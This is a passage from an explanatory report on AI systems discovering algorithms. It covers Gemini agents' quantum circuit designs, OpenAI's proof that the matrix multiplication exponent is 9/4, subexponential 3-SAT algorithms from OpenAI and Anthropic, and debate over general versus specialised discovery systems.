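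| Drug metabolism: energy levels of an enzyme | 481 → 333 | 2.26 billion → 1.31 billion | 2.5 times |

The agents also improved on published methods for parallel Grover search, in which a quantum computer makes several queries at once to find marked items in a list. They reduced the number of rounds of queries by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding all the marked items, and up to 1.22 for finding any one of them. Part of the gain came from combining published ideas.

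The largest improvement in the table is the least impressive, partly because its arcsine baseline dates from 2018. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a more recent circuit for one of the baseline's steps could reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three. Most of the improvement also did not need formal proof. The agents first used only gates whose effect on any given input an ordinary computer can follow, so a program could test candidates within seconds. This search reduced the resources needed by a factor of about 217. The agents then continued in Lean, where they first found improvements that the fast tests could also have checked. Only the last 11 percent came from circuits that those tests could not check.

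The fusion result is more substantial. The program simulates a helium nucleus passing through hydrogen fuel with 218 electrons, to calculate how much energy the nucleus deposits. The number of steps depends on the total strength of the interactions, and the older method has to allow for every state the qubits can represent, including impossible ones with many electrons in the same place. The agents' program switches from describing the electrons by momentum to describing them by position, so it can use the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows at most two electrons at each grid point. For short distances, the simulation needs the value 1 − n, where n is the number of electrons at a point. The circuit computes cos(πn/2), which equals 1 − n when n is zero, one or two. For larger n the result is wrong but stays between −1 and 1, so impossible states no longer increase the number of steps.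 The program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates.

The agents could do this only because the fusion specification required correct results just for physically possible states. The photochemistry specification also required correct results for impossible states, to match its baseline, which ruled out the same saving. Part of the difference between the gains may therefore come from how people wrote the specifications.

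For the enzyme, the researchers added later improvements from other work to the best published estimate, which roughly halved the figure the agents had to beat. The agents improved on it mainly by changing how the circuit stores which term of the calculation to apply, using a mixture of encodings like one an earlier paper had suggested. Ordinary computers can now solve this model of the enzyme, but it remains a useful benchmark because the circuit improvements carry over to larger models that ordinary computers cannot solve.

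None of the three simulations would fit on the first error-corrected machines. Researchers expect those machines to run about a million operations, and even the enzyme program needs more than a thousand times that many T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues write that running the simulations on early hardware will require further improvements of orders of magnitude.

### Two systems, no common task

DeepMind ran AlphaTensor-Quantum and the Gemini agents on different tasks. The tasks overlap most in quantum chemistry, where both systems worked on the routine that applies a selected interaction. AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human design on fragments with up to 10 spin-orbitals, the places an electron can occupy. The agents redesigned the routine for a model with 116 spin-orbitals and cut the T gates in a typical simulation step from 45,800 to 27,402. But the agents had a different baseline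 and goal, and their specifications count each Toffoli gate as four T gates, rather than two as in AlphaTensor-Quantum's results.

The pair does show that general models can now take on quantum problems that AlphaTensor-Quantum could not represent. Its game has no moves for changing how a simulation describes electrons, or for giving up a little accuracy to get a circuit that needs fewer resources. The agents could do both and also write the proofs. They needed less preparation for each problem, since the researchers wrote a new specification instead of training a new network. But writing a good specification took expert knowledge, and the team included researchers who had led the work on the published estimates behind the fusion and enzyme baselines.

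The comparison cannshow which system is better at removing T gates from a given circuit, or whether AlphaTensor-Quantum could further shorten parts of the agents' programs. It also cannot show how much of the agents' success depends on the strength of the model, because all the large runs used Gemini 4 Carbon. Testing the agents on AlphaTensor-Quantum's benchmark would be a natural next experiment, since the circuits are public, but Gemini 4 may have been trained on the published solutions.

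## Matrix multiplication and 3-SAT in 2026: algorithms found by internal models

The Gemini agents that designed quantum programs usually worked to lower a score. In the autumn of 2026, unreleased general models at OpenAI and Anthropic made two larger discoveries, apparently without any such score. An OpenAI model proved that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Models at both companies also found an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT that disproved a hypothesis from 1999. AlphaEvolve, a search loop with an evaluator, had worked on ω a few months earlier, so this is a rare case where such a system can be compared with a general model on the same problem.

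### AlphaEvolve and the fourth decimal place

From the mid-1980s until the autumn of 2026, every improvement to the bound on ω relied on Strassen's laser method. The method starts with a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and combines many copies of it. The combination contains many matrix products, but they overlap. Setting some variables to zero removes the overlaps, and the bound on ω depends on how many products remain and how large they are.

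Deciding what to keep is an optimisation problem with an exact evaluator, but its size makes it difficult. The previous record came from an analysis three levels deep, with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Adding a fourth level allows better bounds but raises the count to about 7 million.

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reported a bound that used the fourth level. They first rewrote the problem so that they could run gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on parallel hardware. This lowered the bound from 2.371339 to about 2.371242. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimisation program, which lowered the bound to 2.371177. People and standard machine-learning methods therefore account for about 60 percent of the gain, and AlphaEvolve for about 40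 percent. The split may understate what AlphaEvolve can do, because the team had probably made the easiest gains before using it.

Other researchers soon improved the bound within the same framework. A public certificate under the name BSD gave 2.371169353, and Zadeh obtained 2.37115924. He made many parts of the construction share the same numbers, so that he had only about 3 percent as many to adjust, and adapted a conventional optimiser to the problem.

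None of these searches could have come near 2.25. In 2015, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that even a broad generalisation of the laser method cannot get below 2.3078 with the family of tensors that all recent records used (recounted in Li, 2026, *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*). AlphaEvolve was improving a program within this framework, which people had chosen, so it could not have passed the limit.

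### Three manuscripts and a new technique

OpenAI's model got past this limit in three manuscripts. The first still used the laser method and improved the old bound only slightly. The second proved that ω is below 2.258, and the third that it is at most 9/4. The drop from Zadeh's bound to 9/4 is about 28 times all the progress that mathematicians and their programs had made since 1990.

Accounts of the release dates differ. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, places the 2.258 bound in late September and the release of the 9/4 preprint on 2 October. But OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is dated 6 October and presents the collection of manuscripts as a new release, so the earlier dates are probably those on the manuscripts. Zadeh's paper is also dated 6 October, so his record lasted hardly any time.

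| Date | Bound on ω | Found by | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | below 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues | laser method, three levels |
| August 2026 | below 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues, with AlphaEvolve | laser method, four levels |
| 2026 | below 2.371169353 | BSD | public certificate without a paper |
| 6 October 2026 | below 2.37115924 | Zadeh | laser method, four levels |
| October 2026 | below 2.258 | OpenAI's internal model | new technique |
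| October 2026 | at most 2.25 | OpenAI's internal model | new technique, applied to polynomials |
| 24 November 2026 | exactly 2.25 | OpenAI's internal model | matching lower bound |

Li traces the advance to one technique. In the 1980s Strassen studied a tensor made of two small pieces that share a set of variables. Merging the pieces into one larger matrix product would prove that ω is below 2.322. But they don't fit together, because when copies of the tensor are combined, the same index is a row number in one piece and a column number in another. The laser method avoids this conflict by keeping the pieces separate, but that wastes part of the structure, and Strassen only reached a bound of 2.479.

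OpenAI's second and third manuscripts show that the pieces can merge after all when enough copies are combined, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Li calls this untwisting. It lowers the bound from Strassen's old tensor to 2.322 in a single step, below any bound from the decades of refinement that followed Strassen's work. The third manuscript applies the technique to tensors for multiplying polynomials, which leads to a bound of 9/4.

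### From polynomials to a matrix algorithm

OpenAI's proof shows that suitable algorithms exist but does not construct them. Two computer scientists published explicit versions before the end of October. Shpilka (2026) gave one in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026) gave a four-stage construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

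**Packing.** A polynomial such as 3 + 2z + 5z² is a list of coefficients, here 3, 2 and 5, and its length is the number of coefficients. Multiplying it by z only shifts the list by one place. Suppose one needs the products of the same polynomial A with four others, P₁ to P₄. Instead of doing four multiplications, one multiplies A by three differences: P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄. Then one shifts the second result by one place and the third by two, and adds them up:

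(AP₁ − zAP₂) + z(AP₂ − zAP₃) + z²(AP₃ − zAP₄) = AP₁ − z³AP₄

The terms in between cancel. If AP₁ has at most three coefficients, it ends before z³AP₄ begins, so one can read AP₁ off directly. The first of the three results then gives AP₂, the second gives AP₃, and the third gives AP₄, so three multiplications produce four products. In the same way, any sufficiently large number c of multiplications produces c + 1 products.

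This does not yet save anything overall, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. But if c is large enough, the sum contains a gap between the end of its first part and the start of its last. Following a construction in OpenAI's third manuscript, Pass fills the gap with part of another product, AQ. He adds one coefficient of Q to each difference in an existing position, so the differences don't get longer. He multiplies these coefficients by a symbol ε to keep them separate from the other results. The middle coefficients of AQ then appear in the gap, multiplied by ε. Dividing by ε recovers them, and dropping every term that still contains ε restores the other products. Standard interpolation then removes ε.

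So c multiplications now give c + 2 results: c + 1 full products and the middle part of one more. For polynomials of length 10, 30 multiplications give 32 results, and the encoded polynomials have length 11. The number of results rises by 2/c, here 6.7 percent, and the length of the polynomials by 3/c, here 10 percent.

The gain from one packing is small, but composing several packings multiplies their gains. Pass arranges polynomials in two variables, x and y, in a square table with c + 2 rows and columns. He packs the columns using x, and the rows using y and a mirrored version of the packing, in which full and middle products swap places. This gives (c + 2)² results from c² multiplications, or 36 results from 16 multiplications when c is 4.

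The next stage can use only products that are full in exactly half of the variables, which in the example is 26 of the 36. With 2d variables, at least 1/(d + 1) of the products qualify. The loss is therefore at most a factor of d + 1, which grows much more slowly than the gain of ((c + 2)/c)^(2d).

**A Strassen-like identity.** So far every product has the same left factor A, but matrix multiplication needs independent pairs of factors. If there are w different left factors, Pass combines them into one polynomial in a new variable that equals the first factor at 0, the second at 1, and so on. He applies the packing at 2w − 1 values of this variable and recovers all the products from the results. The right factors can now be w columns wide, while the packing only multiplies factors with c^(2d) columns.

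With c = 4 and ten variables, this replaces about 10 million products, each 10 million columns wide, with about 20 million products, each about one million columns wide. Exchanging the roles of the two inputs and the output gives two more versions, one reducing the number of rows and the other reducing the inner dimension, which the two matrices share. Pass combines all three versions and repeats the procedure, with slightly longer polynomials each time.

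The result is a fixed recipe like Strassen's, except that it multiplies v-by-v blocks with r products, for some enormous v and r. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is already below every bound from the laser method. It falls to 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. Since log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

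The last stage uses the same block recursion as Strassen's method. For any γ above zero, the number of operations it needs to multiply n-by-n matrices of whole numbers grows no faster than n^(9/4 + γ).

Other mathematicians extended the result within weeks. According to Maier, Houxi Lü generalised its key step, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the 9/4 bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. These three also showed that this kind of argument cannot give a better bound, though a different kind might.

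### Why no algorithm can beat 9/4

On 24 November OpenAI added a 111-page manuscript that rules out an exponent ω of 2. According to Maier, many researchers had expected ω to be 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes barely more work than writing down the answer. Earlier lower bounds could not exclude this, because the best ones showed only that an algorithm needs some constant times n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², and a constant factor does not affect the exponent.

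The new theorem states that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For 2-by-2 matrices, this gives a minimum of three, but mathematicians already knew that the true minimum is seven. The bound exceeds 2.5n² once n passes about 625. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the bound is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications, so there could still be much better algorithms for matrices of ordinary size.

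The proof is by contradiction and takes a detour through a different problem, checking whether all the words in a list are distinct. Maier describes the argument in outline:

1. One can build a network of small components that performs this check, for instance by sorting the list first. Each component looks at no more than three bits.
2. If some algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to compress such networks, and then compress the results again and again.
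3. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for these networks, which grows with the length of the words. It holds even if one network checks many lists at once and shares work between them.
4. Repeated compression would eventually push the cost below this minimum, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

The number 9/4 comes from a geometric argument. The proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of its shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms.

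The theorem about lists may be important in its own right. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that it answers a question about Boolean circuits open since the 1970s. Earlier proofs for such problems had shown only that circuit size must grow at least in proportion to the input. The new bound grows faster than that. Faisal writes that OpenAI had not noticed this, and that two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication.

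The Lean proof covers both the upper and the lower bound, showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for every number system of the kind described above. Its definition of an algorithm allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, so the proof does not cover the manuscript's exact formula for each matrix size. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite number systems without changing the exponent.

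None of these results makes practical computing faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because of its enormous constant factors. Even without those factors, reducing the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations only about fivefold for matrices one million entries wide.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause lists up to three options, at least one of which must hold. For example, setting x and z to true satisfies both "x or y or not z" and "not x or z or w". Solving the problem means deciding whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

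In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms could reduce δ but could not make it shrink towards zero as n grows.

A subexponential algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, which means the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. If an algorithm took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, the exponent would be a tenth of n for 1,024 variables and a twentieth for about a million. Such an algorithm can still be very slow, and Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the discovery does not show that P equals NP. That would require an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n.

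OpenAI announced a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own within hours. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses no randomness and counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. OpenAI's algorithm also counts them and works for clauses of any fixed length. Both companies provide Lean proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

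Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. They typically proved that a faster algorithm for some problem would also give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which people considered impossible. These theorems remain true, but they are no longer evidence that the other problems are hard. The same applies to results based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more demanding version about longer clauses. Some of these problems may still have no faster algorithm.

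The new algorithms have no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the best version of the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input. The version in the main text tries every assignment unless there are at least 2^(10^10) variables. For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, gives a threshold of 10^10000 variables. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI proved in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a running time that is weaker than in the paper's main theorem but still subexponential.

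These thresholds also show why a search like AlphaEvolve's could not have found the algorithm by running and timing candidates. OpenAI's algorithm does the same thing as brute force on every input that a computer can hold, so timing it would not show that it was an advance. Only a proof can show that, and there is no obvious way to score a partly finished proof.

### What the companies have disclosed

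OpenAI attributes its October collection to an "internal frontier model" that it hopes to release. The collection initially contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. After additions on 24 November, it contained 730 manuscripts in 375 groups, according to the Chinese news report *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (凤凰网, 2026).

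The model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 problems fully solved and special cases of another 27 percent solved. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three manuscripts, which contained a sign error and had no Lean proofs.

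The model seems to have worked with very little scaffolding. OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average published result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of the company's chatbot. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. These are averages, so the 9/4 proof and the 3-SAT algorithm may have taken far more.

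Lean probably did not guide the search the way an evaluator guides AlphaEvolve. Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so passing a Lean check was not a condition for publication. OpenAI said it would add more proofs as it obtained them. In an earlier release from August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model wrote the Lean proofs only after it had solved the problems and people had used it to prepare the manuscripts. Solving those ten problems cost about $2,000 in tokens in total.

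Automatic evaluators may still have played a large part in the model's training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a common way to improve mathematical reasoning, but OpenAI's October announcement does not describe how the company trained the model or which tools the model could use. In OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the company describes an earlier model that solved a well-known geometry problem as general-purpose. OpenAI states there that it neither trained that model specifically for mathematics nor built it a system for searching through proof strategies. The company does not say this about the newer model in the October announcement.

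The human contribution is also hard to judge. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt stated only the problem or also suggested an approach. The three manuscripts on upper bounds for ω look like successive steps, each with a better idea than the last. The model may have received its earlier results as a starting point, or a person may have noticed which direction was promising.

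Anthropic attributes its 3-SAT algorithm to an "internal research Claude model" and states that the model found the core of it on 16 October without human input. The abstract leaves out who chose the problem, how many others the model tried, how much computing it used and how it was trained. The paper's page on the publishing site Hexagon labels the text as primarily AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

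## Whether general models have absorbed specialised discovery

General models have partly taken over from specialised systems in discovering algorithms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found their algorithms without the games and search loops that DeepMind had built since 2022. General models now do much of the work of designing searches, and in 2026 they also made discoveries without an obvious score to guide them. But nobody has shown that a general model would beat a specialised system built today for the same problem.

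### The cases side by side

| System | Trained part | Supplied by people | What scored the candidates | Can the model be swapped? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | A network, on its own games and artificial tensors | Tensor encoding, rules, allowed coefficients | Exact algebra and the number of multiplications, or running time | No | Similar operations |
| AlphaDev (2023) | A network, on its own games | Instruction set, reward, test inputs | Tests, plus length or running time | No | Other short routines, after new training |
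| FunSearch (2023) | Codey, a general model, on a large body of code | Skeleton and evaluator | The evaluator | Yes, though StarCoder did somewhat worse | Codey writes other code, and the loop works on other scored problems |
| AlphaTensor-Quantum (2024) | A network, on its own games and artificial examples | Starting circuit, encoding, gadgets | Exact algebra and the number of T gates | No | Nothing beyond removing T gates |
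| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Gemini 2.0, on broad data | Starting program, evaluator, often hints | The evaluator | Yes, as the open copies show | Gemini does many unrelated tasks |
| Quantum program agents (2026) | Gemini 4, on broad data | Formal specifications | Lean proofs and a count of resources | Untested | Gemini does many unrelated tasks |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models (2026) | General models, with undisclosed training | The problem, and perhaps more | No known score during the search | Models from both companies solved the 3-SAT problem | OpenAI's model produced hundreds of other mathematical results |

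From AlphaEvolve on, people had to build less for each new problem, but they still had to understand it well, as the months of work by the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* show.

### How far absorption has gone

Four of the seven cases depend on a general model. AlphaEvolve needs one for its search, but the programs it finds can run without one. Anyone who has the search program evolved in Novikov and colleagues' work on matrices can run it without a language model, and Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines doesn't need Gemini either. In both cases the general model wrote the program in place of an engineer, but the program is just as specialised.

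Whether better models find better algorithms depends on the problem. A stronger model made little difference to FunSearch but helped AlphaEvolve on hard problems. Very small models do badly in every loop, but above that level, cheap models often come close to stronger ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system of this kind, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The paper also reports that models anyone can download gave good results for their cost.

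Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the model will matter more as agents take charge of the search. In a fixed loop, a stronger model can only write better candidates, but if it also plans the search, it can make better decisions about what to try next. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not compare different models on the same task.

One of their experiments suggests that a weak model can get some of the benefit of a stronger one by using its advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, worked on the database scheduling task. At 15 points, the researchers copied the search and had the larger Claude Opus 4.6 read the record of the previous sessions and write advice for the next one. With this advice, Haiku beat its earlier best score within two attempts in 73 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent without it. Two sessions later, the search with advice was ahead in ten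 cases, level in two and behind in three. The experiment had no version in which Haiku wrote its own advice, so some of the gain may have come from pausing to review past work rather than from Opus's help.

General models can now do some of this work without purpose-built machinery, most clearly in mathematics. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model had no internet access or mathematical software. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, and then that it cannot be lower, apparently with very little machinery around it.

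For problems with a score, the best evidence comes from coding agents, which still rely on some software around the model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on five past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, where programmers look for good approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Using Claude Opus 5, at $120 to $200 per contest, AgentDiscover produced programs that would have won all five. At the same cost, OpenEvolve's programs would have placed between 1st and 37th. Claude may have seen solutions to these contests in training, but that applies to both systems. AgentDiscover also adds a database and a server that sends the agent reminders, so the result doesn't show what the model could do alone.

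### The bitter lesson

The general argument for absorption comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

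Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing power can improve a system only by adding human knowledge, which always helps at first. Within a few years, much more computing power becomes available, and search and learning, the methods that can use it, overtake the rest. By then the added knowledge tends to get in the way. Sutton therefore wants AI agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

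Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply this to discovery systems. They argue that a search loop designed in advance is built-in human knowledge, and a bet that its designer understands the problem better than the model will. They find it ironic that systems meant to surpass human design still use a search procedure that people designed. *SimpleEvol* (2026) makes a similar argument about the automated design of heuristics, which are practical rules that give good but not always optimal solutions. It recommends simple loops because they may let improvements in the model lead more directly to better solutions. This view is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that none of 30 loops was reliably better than a greedy one.

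People who favour general models also argue that the cost of training one can be spread over many uses. DeepMind estimates that training the StarCoder model used about as much electricity as 200 FunSearch experiments. Nobody would train such a model for a single mathematical problem, but programmers wanted it anyway. AlphaTensor's training could be justified only by its results on tensors.

A general model has also been trained on the literature. OpenAI (2026) describes how one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the problem, dating from 1946, of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof uses advanced tools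 from algebraic number theory. Specialists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to this problem. AlphaTensor could not have made such a connection, because it was trained only on tensors.

Another argument is that a discovery system built on a general model improves even when nobody works on the problem. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, says in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that newer Gemini models understand code better, so more of their proposals address the actual task and AlphaEvolve needs fewer attempts. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* that the same reinforcement learning system produced the Olympiad result, a near-win in a programming contest and a general-purpose agent.

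A general model can still owe part of its success to targeted work. OpenAI's Olympiad team chose the competition as its goal a few months in advance and spent that time preparing for it. Two of its members, Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that they used only methods they expected to be useful outside mathematics as well, so the model still counts as general.

### What the bitter lesson leaves out

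Sutton's essay gives good reason to expect general methods to increasingly replace hand-built knowledge, but much less reason to expect one model to do everything, because a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, used hardware and software built for chess. AlphaTensor combines search with learning from its own games, as Sutton recommends, but can do almost nothing except find ways to multiply matrices. Language models fit his argument less obviously, because they learn so much from human writing and in that sense contain what people have discovered.

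The experiments with open copies also suggest that discoveries depend heavily on parts of the system other than the language model. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that in searches for mathematical bounds, the choice of what to search through matters far more than the search algorithm, and people made that choice. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute AlphaEvolve's success partly to its staged tests, varied prompts and database of programs. Kohli likewise credits the discoveries to a language model working with an evaluator and a search procedure.

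Conventional methods are often as good as AI systems. Random walks matched AlphaTensor at most sizes, and an enumerative search on a notebook computer reproduced AlphaDev's shortest programs for three and four items. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) gives a newer example, in which the task is to choose a limited number of starting points in a network so that something, such as a piece of news, spreads as far as possible. OpenEvolve and three similar systems, all using the strong general model GPT-5.6 Sol, designed algorithms for this task, but none matched the best classical method at any of the four budgets tested. Two of them arrived at the central idea of IMM, a classical method that samples points at random and works backwards to see which others could have reached them, but their versions did not perform as well.

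The paper's own system, which used the same model, did narrowly beat the classical method. With the largest budget, it reached 60.0 percent of the network, compared with 59.2 percent for the classical method. Unlike the other four systems, it let the model develop its algorithms in an artificial environment. The model could therefore produce a slightly better algorithm, but it needed the artificial environment to do so.

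Some conventional successes built on earlier AI results, though, including Kauers and Moosbauer's record for 5-by-5 matrices and perhaps Herrmann and Pallez's packing rule. Matching a record is usually easier than finding out that it can be broken. For the matrix multiplication exponent, conventional optimisation never came close to the true value of 9/4.

Specialised optimisers also remain useful alongside general models. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls the system only "possibly applicable" to problems that people now solve with genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, a kind of random search that accepts worse solutions less often as it runs. It adds that AlphaEvolve can tune or extend existing tools, in which case those tools stay in use.

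A search loop also limits a model to problems that a program can score. Kohli says that AlphaEvolve works wherever someone has an evaluator they really trust. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a broader claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said that a model can capture what people already know, but that finding something new also takes a search guided by a measurable goal. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the strong version of this claim, since most of OpenAI's came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model's long reasoning may itself be a kind of search, but nobody had to build that search or define a score for each problem.

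### Main model or separate tool

Hassabis has long expected general models to work with specialised ones. Before Gemini's release, The Decoder reported his suggestion that a central model could pass each query to a suitable tool. In August 2025 he treated the division of work between model and tools as an open question. Gallardo's *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes* transcribes a clip in which Hassabis asks "what do you leave as a tool versus put into the main system". He says that anything outside a person's body is a tool, but that software has no such boundary. A general model could learn to play chess well, or it could call on a chess program such as Stockfish or AlphaZero.

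In an April 2026 interview at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis says that general models such as Gemini and Claude will probably use systems like AlphaFold as tools. He does not expect "one giant brain", because it would suffer "too much regression", meaning that it would get worse at things it could already do. He says that putting all the protein data into Gemini would harm its language skills. A general model might train such tools itself, but they would remain separate systems. He also says that the leading general models still play games poorly. When he plays chess against Gemini, it sometimes identifies a move as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays the move anyway.

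Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, thinks models absorb the scaffolding developers build around them after about 12 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. This seems to contradict Hassabis, but Kilpatrick is talking about search loops and similar code, while Hassabis is talking about separately trained networks with their own data. Both could be right, in which case Gemini would absorb AlphaEvolve's loop and AlphaFold would remain separate.

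Hassabis's reason for keeping protein folding separate probably doesn't apply to algorithm discovery, which is mostly mathematics and programming, skills that developers want in the main model anyway. Hsu told Scientific American that OpenAI was already applying the methods from the Olympiad project outside mathematics. Specialised systems are therefore more likely to last where the data are unlike text and code, or where one narrow task comes up so often that speed and cost matter more than flexibility.

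### The experiment nobody has run

Kohli says DeepMind moved from AlphaTensor to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve because it wanted solutions that people could read and debug, even if a neural network might get better results, and because it wanted a system that could search through many kinds of programs. So the move doesn't show that the later systems are better at AlphaTensor's task.

DeepMind did not move steadily from specialised to general systems. It released the specialised AlphaTensor-Quantum after FunSearch, which was based on a language model. AlphaTensor also still holds some records. It could not have found the 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices because its game allowed only whole numbers, a rule DeepMind could have changed. AlphaEvolve also had the advantage of newer chips, three more years of research and a starting program that already used complex numbers.

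The closest thing to a direct comparison inside DeepMind is job scheduling in Google's data centres, where AlphaEvolve's rule did better than a solution from deep reinforcement learning. However, the white paper doesn't compare the effort and computing time that went into each.

Outside DeepMind, Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover and CORAL with TTT-Discover, which trains an open model on each problem. AgentDiscover and CORAL used newer models without further training, GPT-6 Sol for the first two tasks below and Claude Opus 5 for the others:

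| Task | TTT-Discover | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor routine, microseconds (lower is better) | 2,198 | 2,419 | 2,080 |
| Removing noise from pancreas cell data, error (lower is better) | 0.1655 | 0.1676 | 0.1603 |
| AtCoder contest 39, points (higher is better) | 567,062 | 566,654 | 577,217 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9591 | 0.9576 | 0.9628 |

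AgentDiscover beat TTT-Discover on all eight tasks for which both had results, while CORAL lost to TTT-Discover on seven of them. AgentDiscover and CORAL both used newer models than TTT-Discover, without its extra training. They had the same models and budgets as each other, so whether they beat TTT-Discover depended on how they organised the search. But each figure comes from a single run, and most margins are small. TTT-Discover also starts from a general model, so these results don't show how general models compare with a specialised system like AlphaTensor.

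A proper test would need problems that both kinds of system can attempt, such as unusual matrix sizes, sorting routines for a new instruction set, or quantum circuits that nobody has simplified yet. The problems should be new so that the general model cannot have read the answers. Four competitors would be enough:

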